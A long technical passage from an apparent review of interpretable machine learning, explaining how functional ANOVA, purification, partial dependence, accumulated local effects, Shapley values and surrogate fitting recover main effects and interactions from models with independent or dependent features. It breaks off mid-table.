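The main effects of exclusive-or change even more with the distribution of the inputs. When x₁ is nearly always 1, the output is nearly always the opposite of x₂, so a decreasing main effect for x₂ explains most of the variance. A high share for main effects may therefore mean that the model is nearly additive, or that the data rarely contain the combinations of inputs that would reveal its interactions.

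The choice of data is not always obvious. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that the decomposition is unique once the features have a unique distribution, but that analysts in environmental and climate science often cannot settle on one. The same problem arises when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients, because the same model has different main effects in the two patient populations.

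A main effect can also be defined without averaging. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, derive a general formula in which the analyst chooses how to remove a feature. Averaging over the feature gives the functional ANOVA, while fixing it at a reference value gives the anchored decomposition. If the reference value is 0 for both features, AND has no main effects, because changing a single feature from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0. If the reference value is 1 for both, each feature has a main effect of −1 when it is 0, and the pair term adds 1 back when both are 0. The anchored decomposition suits questions about departures from a particular case, but the variances of its terms do not generally add up to the variance of the function.

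Main effects also depend on the scale of the prediction. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, main effects account for six sevenths of the variance of x₁·x₂, and the interaction accounts for the rest. But log(x₁·x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂ has no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues mixed the two functions in varying proportions. Their method recovered logarithmic curves for the pure logarithm, straight lines for the pure product, and an interaction in every case except the pure logarithm. An analyst working with a classifier must therefore choose whether to decompose the log-odds or the probability.

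### Purification

A GA2M already has curves and pair surfaces, but nothing in its formula forces them to follow the functional ANOVA. Purification rearranges them so that they do, without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues designed their algorithm for models made of tables, such as explainable boosting machines and other tree ensembles. For a pair table, it works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row, subtract it from the row, and add it to the curve of the feature that defines the rows.
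2. Do the same for each column and the other feature's curve.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each curve into the intercept.

Each cell's weight is the share of cases that fall in it. If the model has terms that combine three features, the algorithm purifies those first and moves their averages into the pair tables.

We use Version A from the start of this section as a small example and weight all four cells equally. Its pair table contains −1 where both features are 1. The table below gives the pair term by row, starting with x₁ = 0.

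| Stage | Pair term | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0), (0, −1) | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Row averages moved | (0, 0), (+0.5, −0.5) | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column averages moved | (−0.25, +0.25), (+0.25, −0.25) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Curves centred | (−0.25, +0.25), (+0.25, −0.25) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The row averages are 0 and −0.5, and the −0.5 cancels the apparent benefit of x₁. The column averages, +0.25 and −0.25, then cancel the curve for x₂. This produces version D, and starting from version B or C gives the same result.

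One pass through the rows and columns is enough when the weights are equal. Otherwise, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm may need several passes. Lengerich and colleagues state that each iteration at least halves the amount left to move, but that cannot hold for strongly correlated features. For two balanced yes-or-no features with a correlation of 0.9, a full pass leaves 0.9² = 81% of that amount. The algorithm still converges, but more slowly. In Lengerich and colleagues' simulations, with uniform and random weights, nearly everything moved in the first iteration.

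The *interpret* package includes this algorithm as its *purify* function. According to InterpretML's documentation, the function takes a table and its weights and returns the pure table, the main effects it removed and an intercept. By default it processes the dimensions in random order to avoid a bias from always starting with the same one. *pureGAM* (2022) instead imposes purity during training, so no later correction is needed.

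### What purification changed in fitted models

Lengerich and colleagues purified a GA2M, which fits its main effects before its pairwise interactions, and an ensemble of boosted trees with two levels of splits, which fits both together without prioritizing main effects.

On the California housing data, the boosted trees' surface for latitude and longitude showed the highest home prices in the Pacific Ocean, where there are no homes and therefore no data. The surface had combined high values for the latitudes and longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification moved the values belonging to latitude alone or longitude alone into the separate curves for those two features, and the surface no longer showed high prices in the ocean.

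They also trained models to imitate the COMPAS score. Before purification, many of the boosted trees' main effects had the opposite sign to those of the GA2M and of the purified trees. Purification brought the two kinds of model much closer together. An auditor who read the trees' unpurified effects could therefore have been wrong about whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

The GA2M needed less correction, but the correction was sometimes still large. In a model of deaths among intensive-care patients, purification barely changed the age curve but substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Blood urea nitrogen appeared in many interactions, and the pair tables contained some of its main effect even though the curves were fitted first.

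The new curve also depended on the weights. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights for all cells, weights from the training data, and a mixture of the two. Near a blood urea nitrogen level of 50, the three resulting curves had different interpretations. The researchers regard the true distribution of the data as the correct choice of weights, but it has to be estimated, and many cells of a pair table contain few cases. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the pair tables.

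Purification can also change the conclusions of experiments on simulated data. In 2016 Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can detect interactions between genetic variants. They simulated data from five formulas, and their conclusion was pessimistic. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas, treating each variant as a balanced yes-or-no feature. The formula labelled "interaction only" is x₁·x₂, or AND, and main effects carry two thirds of its variance after purification. The one labelled "synergistic", x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂, has main effects three times as large and an interaction of the same size. Lengerich and colleagues concluded, more favourably, that among equally strong interactions the forests more readily found those whose features had strong main effects.

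### When features are dependent

The formulas based on conditional averages fail when features are dependent, and real features are rarely independent. Suppose the two features of the AND function agree in 80% of cases. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.4, and the other two have probability 0.1 each. Each feature still equals 1 in half of all cases, but the mean output is now 0.4.

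When x₁ is 1, x₂ is usually 1 as well, so the average output is 0.8. The earlier formula would give x₁ and x₂ each a main effect of ±0.4. Each main effect would include part of the other feature's effect. The pair term would have to compensate, averaging −0.24 among cases with x₁ = 1, so it would still contain an effect of x₁ alone.

In 2007 Hooker proposed a definition for such data, building on work by Charles Stone. Common diagnostics, Hooker argued, can put too much weight on how a function behaves where data hardly ever occur. The new definition weights the function by the joint distribution of the features and requires hierarchical orthogonality: each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own features. In symbols, if S is a set of features, T is any strict subset of S, and g is any function of the features in T,

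E[f_S(x_S) · g(x_T)] = 0

For a pair, this means that f₁₂ averages zero at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂. Purification enforces this condition when its weights are the true shares of cases. The condition does not require f₁ and f₂ to be uncorrelated, because neither effect's set of features contains the other's. Köhler and colleagues use a looser condition, which compares the pair effects as a group with the main effects as a group.

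For the correlated AND function, the only solution has main effects of ±0.25, the same as with independent features. The interaction is +0.1 when the features agree and −0.4 when they differ. Among cases with x₁ = 1, the interaction averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, as required.

The total variance is 0.24. The interaction accounts for 0.04 of this, or 17%, and the main effects jointly account for the other 83%. Dividing the 83% between the two features is harder because their main effects tend to rise and fall together. Each main effect has a variance of 0.0625, and their covariance contributes another 0.075. Chastaing and colleagues define generalised Sobol indices that add each term's covariances to its own variance. Here the indices are 42% for each feature and 17% for the interaction. The indices always add up to 1, but one can be negative if a feature's effect tends to cancel the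 others.

Stronger dependence makes the AND function look more additive. If the features agreed in 99% of cases, the interaction would account for only about 1% of the variance. Almost all cases would be (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a sum of two curves can fit those two points perfectly.

### When the solution is unique

Hooker's condition singles out one decomposition only if the dependence between features is not too extreme. Chastaing and colleagues prove that it does so if, for every split of the features into two groups, there is a constant M above zero such that the joint density is everywhere at least M times the product of the two groups' own densities. Roughly, any values that occur in one group must also occur together with any values that occur in the other, and not vanishingly rarely. In the correlated AND example, the rarest combinations have probability 0.1, compared with 0.25 under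 independence, so the assumption holds with M = 0.4. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding's decomposition* (2023) proves uniqueness under two other assumptions, which rule out perfect functional dependence between features and degenerate statistical dependence.

Duplicate features break all these assumptions. If two features are always equal, a main effect can be assigned to either one or split between them in any proportion. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) test their method on the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, where each feature is 0, 1 or 2 and x₃ is a copy of x₂. The method assigns 78% of the variance to x₁, 11% to x₂, 11% to the interaction of x₁ and x₂, and none to x₃. It considers the features in order, so x₃ adds nothing after x₂. If x₃ came before x₂,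 x₃ would get the credit instead.

A related problem arises when some combinations of feature values are missing from the data. Suppose two binary features are never both 1. A constant and two main effects can then reproduce any function of the three remaining combinations. Exclusive-or, for example, equals x₁ + x₂ on all of them. Ferrere and colleagues prefer this simplest version, which has no interaction. Tables with many categorical features have many such gaps. Their mushroom dataset has 22 features and about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, but only 8,124 observed cases. Main effects alone reproduced a classifier's predictions on those cases almost perfectly, but we can infer little from this about the combinations that never occurred.

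### An explicit form for the terms

Until recently, the theorems for dependent features proved that a unique solution exists but did not give the form of its terms. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing it in practice as a difficult open problem, because closed formulas exist only for independent inputs. Two papers by Ferrere and colleagues now provide explicit building blocks, the first for categorical features and the second, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, for continuous ones.

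The idea is to divide by the density. For two continuous features between −1 and 1, the building blocks of the interaction are, up to a constant,

ξₘₙ(x₁, x₂) = φₘ(x₁) · φₙ(x₂) / p₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here p₁₂ is the joint density of the two features, and φₘ is a Legendre polynomial of degree m, one of a standard family of curves. For every degree from 1 upwards, these polynomials integrate to zero. To check Hooker's condition, multiply ξₘₙ by any function g(x₁) and average over the data. Averaging multiplies by p₁₂, which cancels the denominator and leaves

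∫ φₘ(x₁) g(x₁) dx₁ · ∫ φₙ(x₂) dx₂ = 0

The second integral is zero, so the product is zero for any g. The building blocks for a main effect have the same form, φₘ(x₁)/p₁(x₁). Interactions among more features use more polynomials and the joint density of all the features involved.

The categorical version replaces the polynomials with signs. In the correlated AND example, the single building block for the interaction is +1/0.4 = 2.5 when the features agree and −1/0.1 = −10 when they differ. Multiplying it by 0.04 gives +0.1 and −0.4, the interaction found above. If a combination never occurs, its contribution is missing from the average and the terms may no longer cancel. For example, with two yes-or-no features that are never both 1, the pair's building block averages −1 instead of 0. This contradicts, for interactions, the paper's claim that orthogonality holds for any set of possible combinations.

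For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one set of coefficients for these building blocks. They also prove that the blocks for each set of features, weighted by their coefficients, add up to that set's term in Hooker's decomposition. The blocks form a Riesz basis, so a small change in the function can cause only a correspondingly small change in the coefficients, even though the blocks need not be orthogonal. If the features are independent, the terms are the same as Hoeffding's.

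The theorem therefore lets an analyst find main effects by regression, estimating coefficients from a black box's predictions. It requires the features to lie in a bounded box and their joint density to stay between two positive limits throughout that box. Duplicate features, empty regions and normally distributed features, whose density falls towards zero, all violate these conditions. The densities are also unknown in practice, and the paper leaves open how errors in estimating them affect the curves.

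## How are main effects recovered from a black box after training?

The functional ANOVA defines the main effects of a black box, but its formulas require the distribution of the features. Analysts rarely know this distribution and usually have only a sample of cases and the ability to query the model. Some methods average the model's predictions, or changes in them, at each value of a feature. Others fit a sum of simple functions to the predictions. Given enough data, both approaches lead to the same main effects if the features are independent, but they can produce different curves for the same model if the features are dependent. With dependent features, some methods also rely on predictions for combinations of values that never occur.

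### Partial dependence and conditional plots

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, gives every case in the sample the same value z of one feature, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

PDᵢ(z) = (1/n) Σ F(z, x₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over the n cases, and x₋ᵢ stands for a case's other features. To find the partial dependence on age at 60, we set every case's age to 60 and average the new predictions. Repeating this at other ages gives the curve. Tan and colleagues point out that we need to centre the curves before adding them. Each curve includes the model's average prediction, so the sum of ten curves would otherwise include it ten times.

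In the AND example, the two features are independent and each is 1 half the time. If we set x₁ to 1 in every case, the average output is 0.5, and if we set it to 0, the average is 0. The centred curve, which is the main effect of x₁, is therefore +0.25 when x₁ is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0.

Averaging hides any interaction whose positive and negative parts cancel, as the flat curve for the product x₁·x₂ showed earlier. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe how to detect such interactions with an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each case before any averaging. Lines with different shapes reveal an interaction.

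A conditional plot averages only the cases that really have the value z, or a value close to it:

Mᵢ(z) = E[F | xᵢ = z]

Some authors call a plot of the model's average prediction given a feature's value a marginal plot, although it uses the conditional distribution of the other features. After centring, this average is Hoeffding's formula for a main effect, which is correct only when the features are independent.

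In the correlated version, the two features agree in 80% of cases. The partial dependence curve still has a range of 0.5, because it ignores their correlation. The conditional plot has a range of 0.8, because it includes part of the effect of x₂.

*Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) gives an example of this error in a model with no interactions. The model adds x₁ and x₂, where x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise. Raising x₁ alone by 1 raises the prediction by 1, but the conditional plot for x₁ has a slope of 2 because x₂ tends to rise with x₁. A conditional plot can also show an effect for a feature that the model does not use.

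Partial dependence avoids this error by querying the model on made-up cases. In the correlated AND example, when x₁ = 1, x₂ is 0 in half of the queries but in 20% of the real cases. If the features always agreed, half of the queries would be for combinations that never occur. A model that computes x₁·x₂ and a model that returns x₁ would then give the same prediction for every real case, but their partial dependence curves for x₁ would have ranges of 0.5 and 1, respectively.

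Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves to 200 cases that lay close to the line x₂ = x₁, with x₁ + x₂² as the outcome. The tree's partial dependence curve for x₁ was far too high at small values of x₁ because it averaged in predictions for combinations of a small x₁ and a large x₂, where the tree had no data and overestimated the outcome. The conditional plots were no better. Each combined the effects of both features, so the plots for x₁ and x₂ almost coincided.

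Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 simulated datasets. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed. Many of the partial dependence curves were still far from the true ones, so an accurate model does not guarantee a reliable curve. The curves correctly averaged the network's predictions, but many of those predictions were for regions where the training data did not constrain the network.

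To extend partial dependence to pairs, we fix two features at a time, average the predictions and subtract the two single-feature curves. When features are dependent, the remainder may not be an interaction. In an example by Iwasawa and Matsumori, the model predicts x₁·x₂·x₃. All three features average zero, x₁ and x₂ are correlated so that their product averages 1, and x₃ is independent of both. The curve for x₃ is then x₃ itself, and the curve for x₁ is zero. If we fix x₁ and x₃, the predictions average zero, so subtracting the curves leaves −x₃ as the "interaction" of x₁ and x₃, although it depends only on x₃. Friedman's H-statistic, a common measure of interaction strength, relies on the same subtraction. Iwasawa and Matsumori's correction is to compute the pair surface first and then subtract that surface's own partial dependence curves.

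### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, query the model twice, with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
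3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then centre the curve.

The subtraction removes the effects of the other features. For the model x₁ + x₂², moving x₁ from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the prediction by 0.1 whatever x₂ is. ALE therefore returns the correct curves for any additive model, even if its features are correlated. In Apley's simulation, the ALE curves were close to the true ones for all 50 networks.

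Each ALE query moves a case only to an end of its own interval, so the query stays near the data if the intervals are narrow. ALE also needs only two predictions per case for each feature, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE. For a two-feature surface on a 50-by-50 grid, it needs 625 times as many.

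The curve is ambiguous for a yes-or-no feature, because it has only one step, from 0 to 1, and the size of that step depends on which cases are averaged. In the correlated AND function, this step in x₁ changes the output by 1 if x₂ is 1 and by 0 otherwise. The average change is 0.8 among cases with x₁ = 1, 0.2 among cases with x₁ = 0, and 0.5 among all cases. The choice of cases matters much less for a continuous feature with narrow intervals.

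Interactions can also change an ALE curve when features are correlated. Suppose a model predicts x₁·x₂, and both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. Partial dependence is flat, but the ALE curve for x₁ is

(ρ/2)(x₁² − 1)

With a positive correlation, x₂ usually has the same sign as x₁, so raising x₁ usually lowers the product where x₁ is negative and raises it where x₁ is positive, which gives a U-shaped curve. (Apley prints the formula without the division by 2, but the definition requires it.) Apley considers the choice between these two curves "largely academic", because nobody should interpret the main effects alone when an interaction is this strong.

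Köhler and colleagues cite Grömping's objection that ALE does not always reproduce the straight lines of a linear model. The objection must concern linear models with product terms, since ALE reproduces the lines whenever the model is additive. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂, for example, correlation between the features adds a U-shape to the straight line for x₁.

### Averaged Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a single prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the average prediction when we know only the features in the set S. We then reveal the features one by one and record how much each changes v. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two features,

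φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

For the AND function with independent, fair features, v(none) is 0.25. At (1, 1), knowing either feature alone raises the average output to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. At (1, 0), knowing only x₁ gives 0.5, while knowing x₂ gives 0 whether or not we also know x₁.

| Case | First half of φ₁ | Second half of φ₁ | Shapley value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
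| (1, 1) | ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) | ½ × (1 − 0.5) | 0.375 |
| (1, 0) | ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) | ½ × (0 − 0) | 0.125 |

Both cases have x₁ = 1, but their Shapley values differ. According to Ferrere and colleagues, when features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, which is half of a pair effect and a third of a three-way effect. Here the main effect is 0.25 in both cases, and half of the interaction is +0.125 in one and −0.125 in the other.

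A plot of Shapley values against the feature is therefore a scatter of points. To get a curve, Tan and colleagues average the points at each value of the feature. If the features are independent, the interactions average out and leave the main effect, which is 0.25 at x₁ = 1. Few cases share the same value of a continuous feature, so in practice the analyst has to smooth the scatter.

When features are dependent, the curve depends on how we define v(S). Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features from the whole sample, as partial dependence does, so they also use predictions for unrealistic cases. Observational Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the known features. Like conditional plots, they can give a nonzero value to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ. The observational Shapley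 value of x₂ is (ρ/2)·x₂, while the interventional value is zero.

For the correlated AND function, the averaged interventional values again give a curve with a range of 0.5. Exact values take a lot of computation because every subset of features needs its own average. With 20 features, there are about a million subsets for each case. TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree ensembles, uses the structure of the trees to avoid most of this work.

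### A test with known interactions

Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of recovered curves on a function with known interactions. They started from the additive formula of their earlier simulation, F₁, and added three interactions:

F₂ = F₁ + x₁·x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃·x₅·x₆)

A large neural network was trained on 50,000 simulated cases in which all the features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Its curves were then recovered by partial dependence, averaged Shapley values and additive distillation.

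The fourth feature is the clearest example because it appears in two terms of F₁. One is the bump exp(−2x₄²), which falls by 0.86 from the centre to either end. The other is the interaction |x₃|^(2|x₄|), whose average over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄| + 1), a curve with a sharp peak at zero. The sum of the bump and this average falls by 1.53. The recovered curves followed this taller, more pointed shape much more closely than the original bump. By contrast, the product x₁·x₂ averages zero over either feature, so it left the curves for x₁ and x₂ almost unchanged.

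The methods differ in how they allocate interactions to single features. Partial dependence averages an interaction over the other features. Shapley values divide it equally among its features in each case, and these shares are then averaged over cases. Distillation adds whatever single-feature curve fits the interaction best. Tan and colleagues conclude that the allocations differ slightly and are all valid.

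But this experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The features were independent, so all three methods had the same target, the main effect from the functional ANOVA. For x₄, this effect includes the sharp peak. The differences that Tan and colleagues describe are mostly in smoothness. Partial dependence gave the smoothest curves, the distilled trees produced steps, and the averaged Shapley values relied on fewer points. These differences look like estimation errors rather than different ways of allocating an interaction.

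### Additive distillation

For its additive copy of the black box, distillation chooses an intercept h₀ and curves hᵢ that minimise

(1/n) Σ [F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − … − hₚ(xₚ)]²

where p is the number of features and the sum runs over the n cases. Tan and colleagues tried two kinds of curves, cubic splines and the boosted trees of the InterpretML software. They could also add pair surfaces to the copy.

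The method normally queries the black box only for real cases, so strange predictions elsewhere cannot affect the fit. It also compensates for dependence between features, because it fits all the curves together. For the correlated AND function, the best additive copy has curves of ±0.25, a range of 0.5. These curves are also the main effects under Hooker's condition. The best copy and Hooker's main effects must agree when there are only two features, because the copy's errors average zero at every value of either feature.

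Strongly correlated features are harder to separate. In data on bicycle rentals, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, and retrained the black box. The data also included the "feeling" temperature, which had a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature. Although the change depended only on the actual temperature, a bump appeared in the curves for both. For comparison, they raised the number of rentals at humidity levels between 55 and 65. Humidity had a correlation of at most 0.35 with any other feature.

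Tan and colleagues attribute the second bump to the way additive explanations distribute effects across correlated features. The network may also have contributed to it. The two temperatures were nearly interchangeable in the training data, so the network could have used either or both to learn the increase. If it used both, an accurate copy of the network would also show two bumps.

### Fitting main effects and interactions together

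Maximum interpretation decomposition (MID), which Asashiba and colleagues implement in the R package midr, fits curves and pair surfaces together. It minimises the uninterpreted variation ratio, which is 1 minus the fidelity R² of all the fitted terms. Each pair surface must satisfy Hooker's condition, so it cannot contain a main effect. For continuous features, the software enforces this condition along grid lines. If several solutions fit equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared effects.

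This last rule matters when features are duplicates. In the earlier example, one model returns x₁·x₂ and the other returns x₁, and the two features always agree. MID uses only the predictions for real cases, which are identical for the two models, so it gives both the same explanation. Each feature gets a curve with a range of 0.5, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. Asashiba and colleagues call this property pragmatic stability and point out that partial dependence lacks it. But MID attributes half of the effect to x₂ even in the model that uses only x₁, so it can describe the predictions well and still be wrong about which features the model uses.

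When Asashiba and colleagues repeated Apley's simulation, the MID curves stayed close to the ALE curves and to the true formula in every run. In another example, they explained a neural network with 10 features by fitting 10 curves and 45 pair surfaces. The uninterpreted share was tiny on both training and new cases, but it was over four times larger on the new ones, which shows that a surrogate can overfit the black box it explains.

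The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of features. With 16 features and 25 parameters for each curve and each surface, there are 3,400. On 10,000 cases, the fit took 18 to 55 seconds with most of the algorithms Asashiba and colleagues tested, and half an hour with the slowest.

Ferrere and colleagues also use least squares, but with the building blocks described earlier, polynomials divided by densities, which satisfy Hooker's condition from the start. The estimator works in four steps:

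1. Choose the largest interaction order K and the highest polynomial degree M.
2. Estimate the density of each feature, and of each combination up to order K, from the sample.
3. Divide the polynomials by these estimated densities.
4. Find the coefficients that best reproduce the black box's predictions for the sample.

The method queries the model only for the cases in the sample, but it depends on density estimates. For categorical features, it can use the observed share of each combination instead. If a density estimate is too low in a sparse region, the blocks there are too large and no longer exactly satisfy Hooker's condition. In six real datasets, Ferrere and colleagues found only small deviations, at most about 0.1, where 0 means the condition holds exactly. They offer the estimator as a proof of concept and leave its statistical errors for later work.

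Ferrere and colleagues also tested several explanation methods on a known function of x₁ and x₂, with a third feature that was correlated with both but had no effect. All the methods gave the third feature a curve close to zero. The test was fairly easy, because the formula for the features' distribution limits the correlation between any two of them to less than one third.

Including pairs of features quickly makes the estimator large. With polynomials up to degree 5, it has 741 coefficients for 8 features. For the 81 features of a dataset on superconducting materials, it would have 81,406, almost four times the number of cases. Ferrere and colleagues fitted only main effects to their models of these data. With only main effects (K = 1), the method is a form of additive distillation with an unusual set of curves.

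Iwasawa and Matsumori argue that Hooker's decomposition does not guarantee the correct curves for a simple sum such as x₁ + x₂. This seems mistaken, because the two centred lines, with no interaction, satisfy Hooker's condition however the features are correlated. They are therefore the solution whenever it is unique. The conditional averages in Hoeffding's original formulas do lack this guarantee.

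### Decomposing a tree ensemble

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, uses the structure of the trees instead of estimating densities. A tree's predictions change only at its cuts, so a finite table can describe each of its effects. TreeHFD handles one tree at a time:

1. Collect all the cuts that the tree makes on each feature. They divide that feature's range into intervals, and the intervals of two features form a grid.
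2. Assign an unknown value to each interval and to each cell of each grid.
3. Find the values that best reproduce the tree's predictions while keeping the averages required by Hooker's condition close to zero.
4. Add up the results for all the trees.

For a single tree that computes the correlated AND function, this gives the main effects and interaction found earlier under Hooker's condition. Lengerich and colleagues' purification gives the same result if the cell weights are correct. TreeHFD estimates these weights by counting the sample cases in each cell.

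Some cells may contain no cases, because each grid is finer than its tree's leaves. TreeHFD gives an empty cell the value of its largest non-empty neighbour. The algorithm treats the trees separately because combining all their cuts into one grid would create far more empty cells. However, this means that Hooker's condition holds for each tree but only approximately for the whole ensemble.

Bénard tested the method on six normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The outcome was sin(2πx₁) + x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ plus noise, and the black box was an ensemble of 100 boosted trees. Although x₂ appears only in a product, its correlation with x₁ gives it a main effect of 0.4(x₂² − 1), with a variance of 0.32. The TreeHFD curve for this effect had an average squared error of 0.01. TreeSHAP's main-effect curve had an error of 0.23, about 70% of the effect's variance.

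The comparison favours TreeHFD because Bénard measured the errors against the decomposition that TreeHFD aims to estimate. But most of TreeSHAP's terms, though not its curve for x₂, were closer to that decomposition than to the theoretical interventional Shapley terms. The errors also include the black box's own mistakes, because the target comes from the true formula. With a random forest instead of boosted trees, TreeHFD's error for x₁ rose from 0.02 to 0.15.

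Bénard checked how well each method separated interactions from main effects on the seven real datasets that allowed a comparison. The largest correlation between an interaction and one of its own main effects ranged from 0.003 to 0.07 for TreeHFD and from 0.13 to 0.85 for TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP's curves were also noisier, with small changes in a feature sometimes causing large changes in its contribution.

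TreeHFD's running time grows linearly with the number of cases but exponentially with tree depth, so it suits boosted ensembles, whose trees are usually shallow. For random forests, the user can ignore the deepest splits. By default, the method estimates only main effects and pairwise interactions.

### Whole levels or individual features

Köhler and colleagues also fit a surrogate to the predictions, but they separate its terms by a different rule. Their method has three steps:

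1. Sample cases and record the black box's predictions. The cases can come from the training data, a regular grid or any other distribution of interest.
2. Fit a neural additive model with a subnetwork for every feature, every pair and every larger combination. Continue training until the model reproduces the predictions almost perfectly, since overfitting is not a concern when the aim is an exact decomposition.
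3. Start with the interaction of all the features. Remove everything that the smaller terms could explain and add it to those terms. Then do the same at each lower level, down to the pairs.

The last step doesn't require retraining. It uses the outputs of each subnetwork's last hidden layer as the columns of a regression, so it needs only matrix calculations.

Köhler and colleagues require the sum of all effects at one level to be uncorrelated with the sum of all effects at lower levels, a rule they call stacked orthogonality. Many decompositions satisfy this rule. For the AND function, for example, it allows the main effects to be zero and the interaction to contain everything. Their algorithm is stricter because it removes from each level whatever any combination of lower-level terms could explain. The main effects that remain are the best additive approximation to the black box, which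 is also the target of additive distillation.

Hooker's condition instead requires each interaction to be uncorrelated only with lower-order functions of its own features. With two features, both conditions give the same results. With three or more dependent features, an interaction between x₁ and x₂ may be correlated with x₃. Hooker's condition allows this correlation, but stacked orthogonality removes it by changing the curve for x₃.

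We can see the difference by adding a third feature to the AND function. Let x₁ and x₂ again be independent and fair. The model ignores x₃, which is 1 in 90% of cases where x₁ and x₂ agree and in 10% of cases where they differ. Under Hooker's condition, x₃ has no effect, and the curves for x₁ and x₂ still take the values ±0.25.

Since x₃ predicts whether the other two features agree, it can stand in for their interaction. The best additive approximation therefore gives x₃ a curve of ±0.2, almost as large as the curves for the features the model uses. This raises the share of variance that the main effects explain from 67% to 88%. The pair level is then the interaction minus the new curve for x₃, so it also depends on x₃ and can no longer be shown on a heat map of x₁ and x₂.

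The table below gives the results for this example and for the product of two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5. The curves for the product all have the form c·(x₁² − 1) and differ only in c.

| Method | c for the product x₁·x₂ | Curve for the ignored feature x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | flat |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.25 | flat |
| Averaged interventional Shapley values | 0.25 | flat |
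| Fit with pairs under Hooker's condition | 0.4 | flat |
| Additive distillation or stacked orthogonality | 0.4 | ±0.2 |
| Conditional plot | 0.5 | ±0.2 |

MID and the estimator of Ferrere and colleagues belong in the fourth row if they include pairs and in the fifth if they include only main effects. Leaving out the pairs can therefore change the main-effect curves. A method that gives x₃ a curve of ±0.2 is unreliable for finding out whether the model uses x₃, but that curve is correct if the goal is the closest possible summary in single-feature curves.

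Stacked orthogonality has the advantage of splitting the variance exactly between levels. Köhler and colleagues call the main effects' share I₁ and the pairs' share I₂. They tested the method on synthetic functions of ten correlated features, with known main effects, pair effects and a ten-way interaction. In three scenarios with 2,000 cases, I₁ averaged 51%, 92% and 98%. The method recovered the main-effect curves well but smoothed some of the sharper bends.

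A complete surrogate for ten features needs 1,023 subnetworks, and the number doubles with each additional feature. Köhler and colleagues therefore let users choose which effects to see, and the method combines all the others into a single large term. In the version published in November 2025, they apply the method to a model of the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed and judge the resulting effects plausible.

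## How closely do the two sets of curves agree?

The curves recovered from a black box look much like an additive model's own curves. Researchers have compared the two in several ways, which are easy to confuse because a plot of two overlapping lines looks the same whichever models it describes.

| Curves compared | Possible sources of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Native curves of an additive model, and curves recovered from the same model | the recovery method |
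| Native curves of an additive model, and curves recovered from a separately trained black box | the recovery method, or a real difference between the models |
| Native or recovered curves, and a known formula | the recovery method, the model or the limited data |

Choosing between an EBM and a black box with post-hoc explanations requires comparing the EBM's curves with those recovered from a separately trained black box. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how much error the recovery method adds, which a test on a single additive model can measure.

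### Recovering curves that are already known

Ferrere and colleagues ran this test with EBMs on four real datasets and NAMs on two of them. In their plots, a solid line shows the native curve and a dashed line shows the curve their estimator recovered by querying the same model. The plots include no black-box models. The paper doesn't report the distance between the two lines, so readers have to judge the match by eye.

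The paper reports a reconstruction R² for each model, which is the fidelity R² of all the recovered effects together. The table covers boosted trees (trained with XGBoost), ordinary neural networks, EBMs with ten pair terms, and NAMs. "Main" means the estimator fitted only main effects, and "pairs" means it also fitted pair effects.

| Dataset (features) | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM | NAM |
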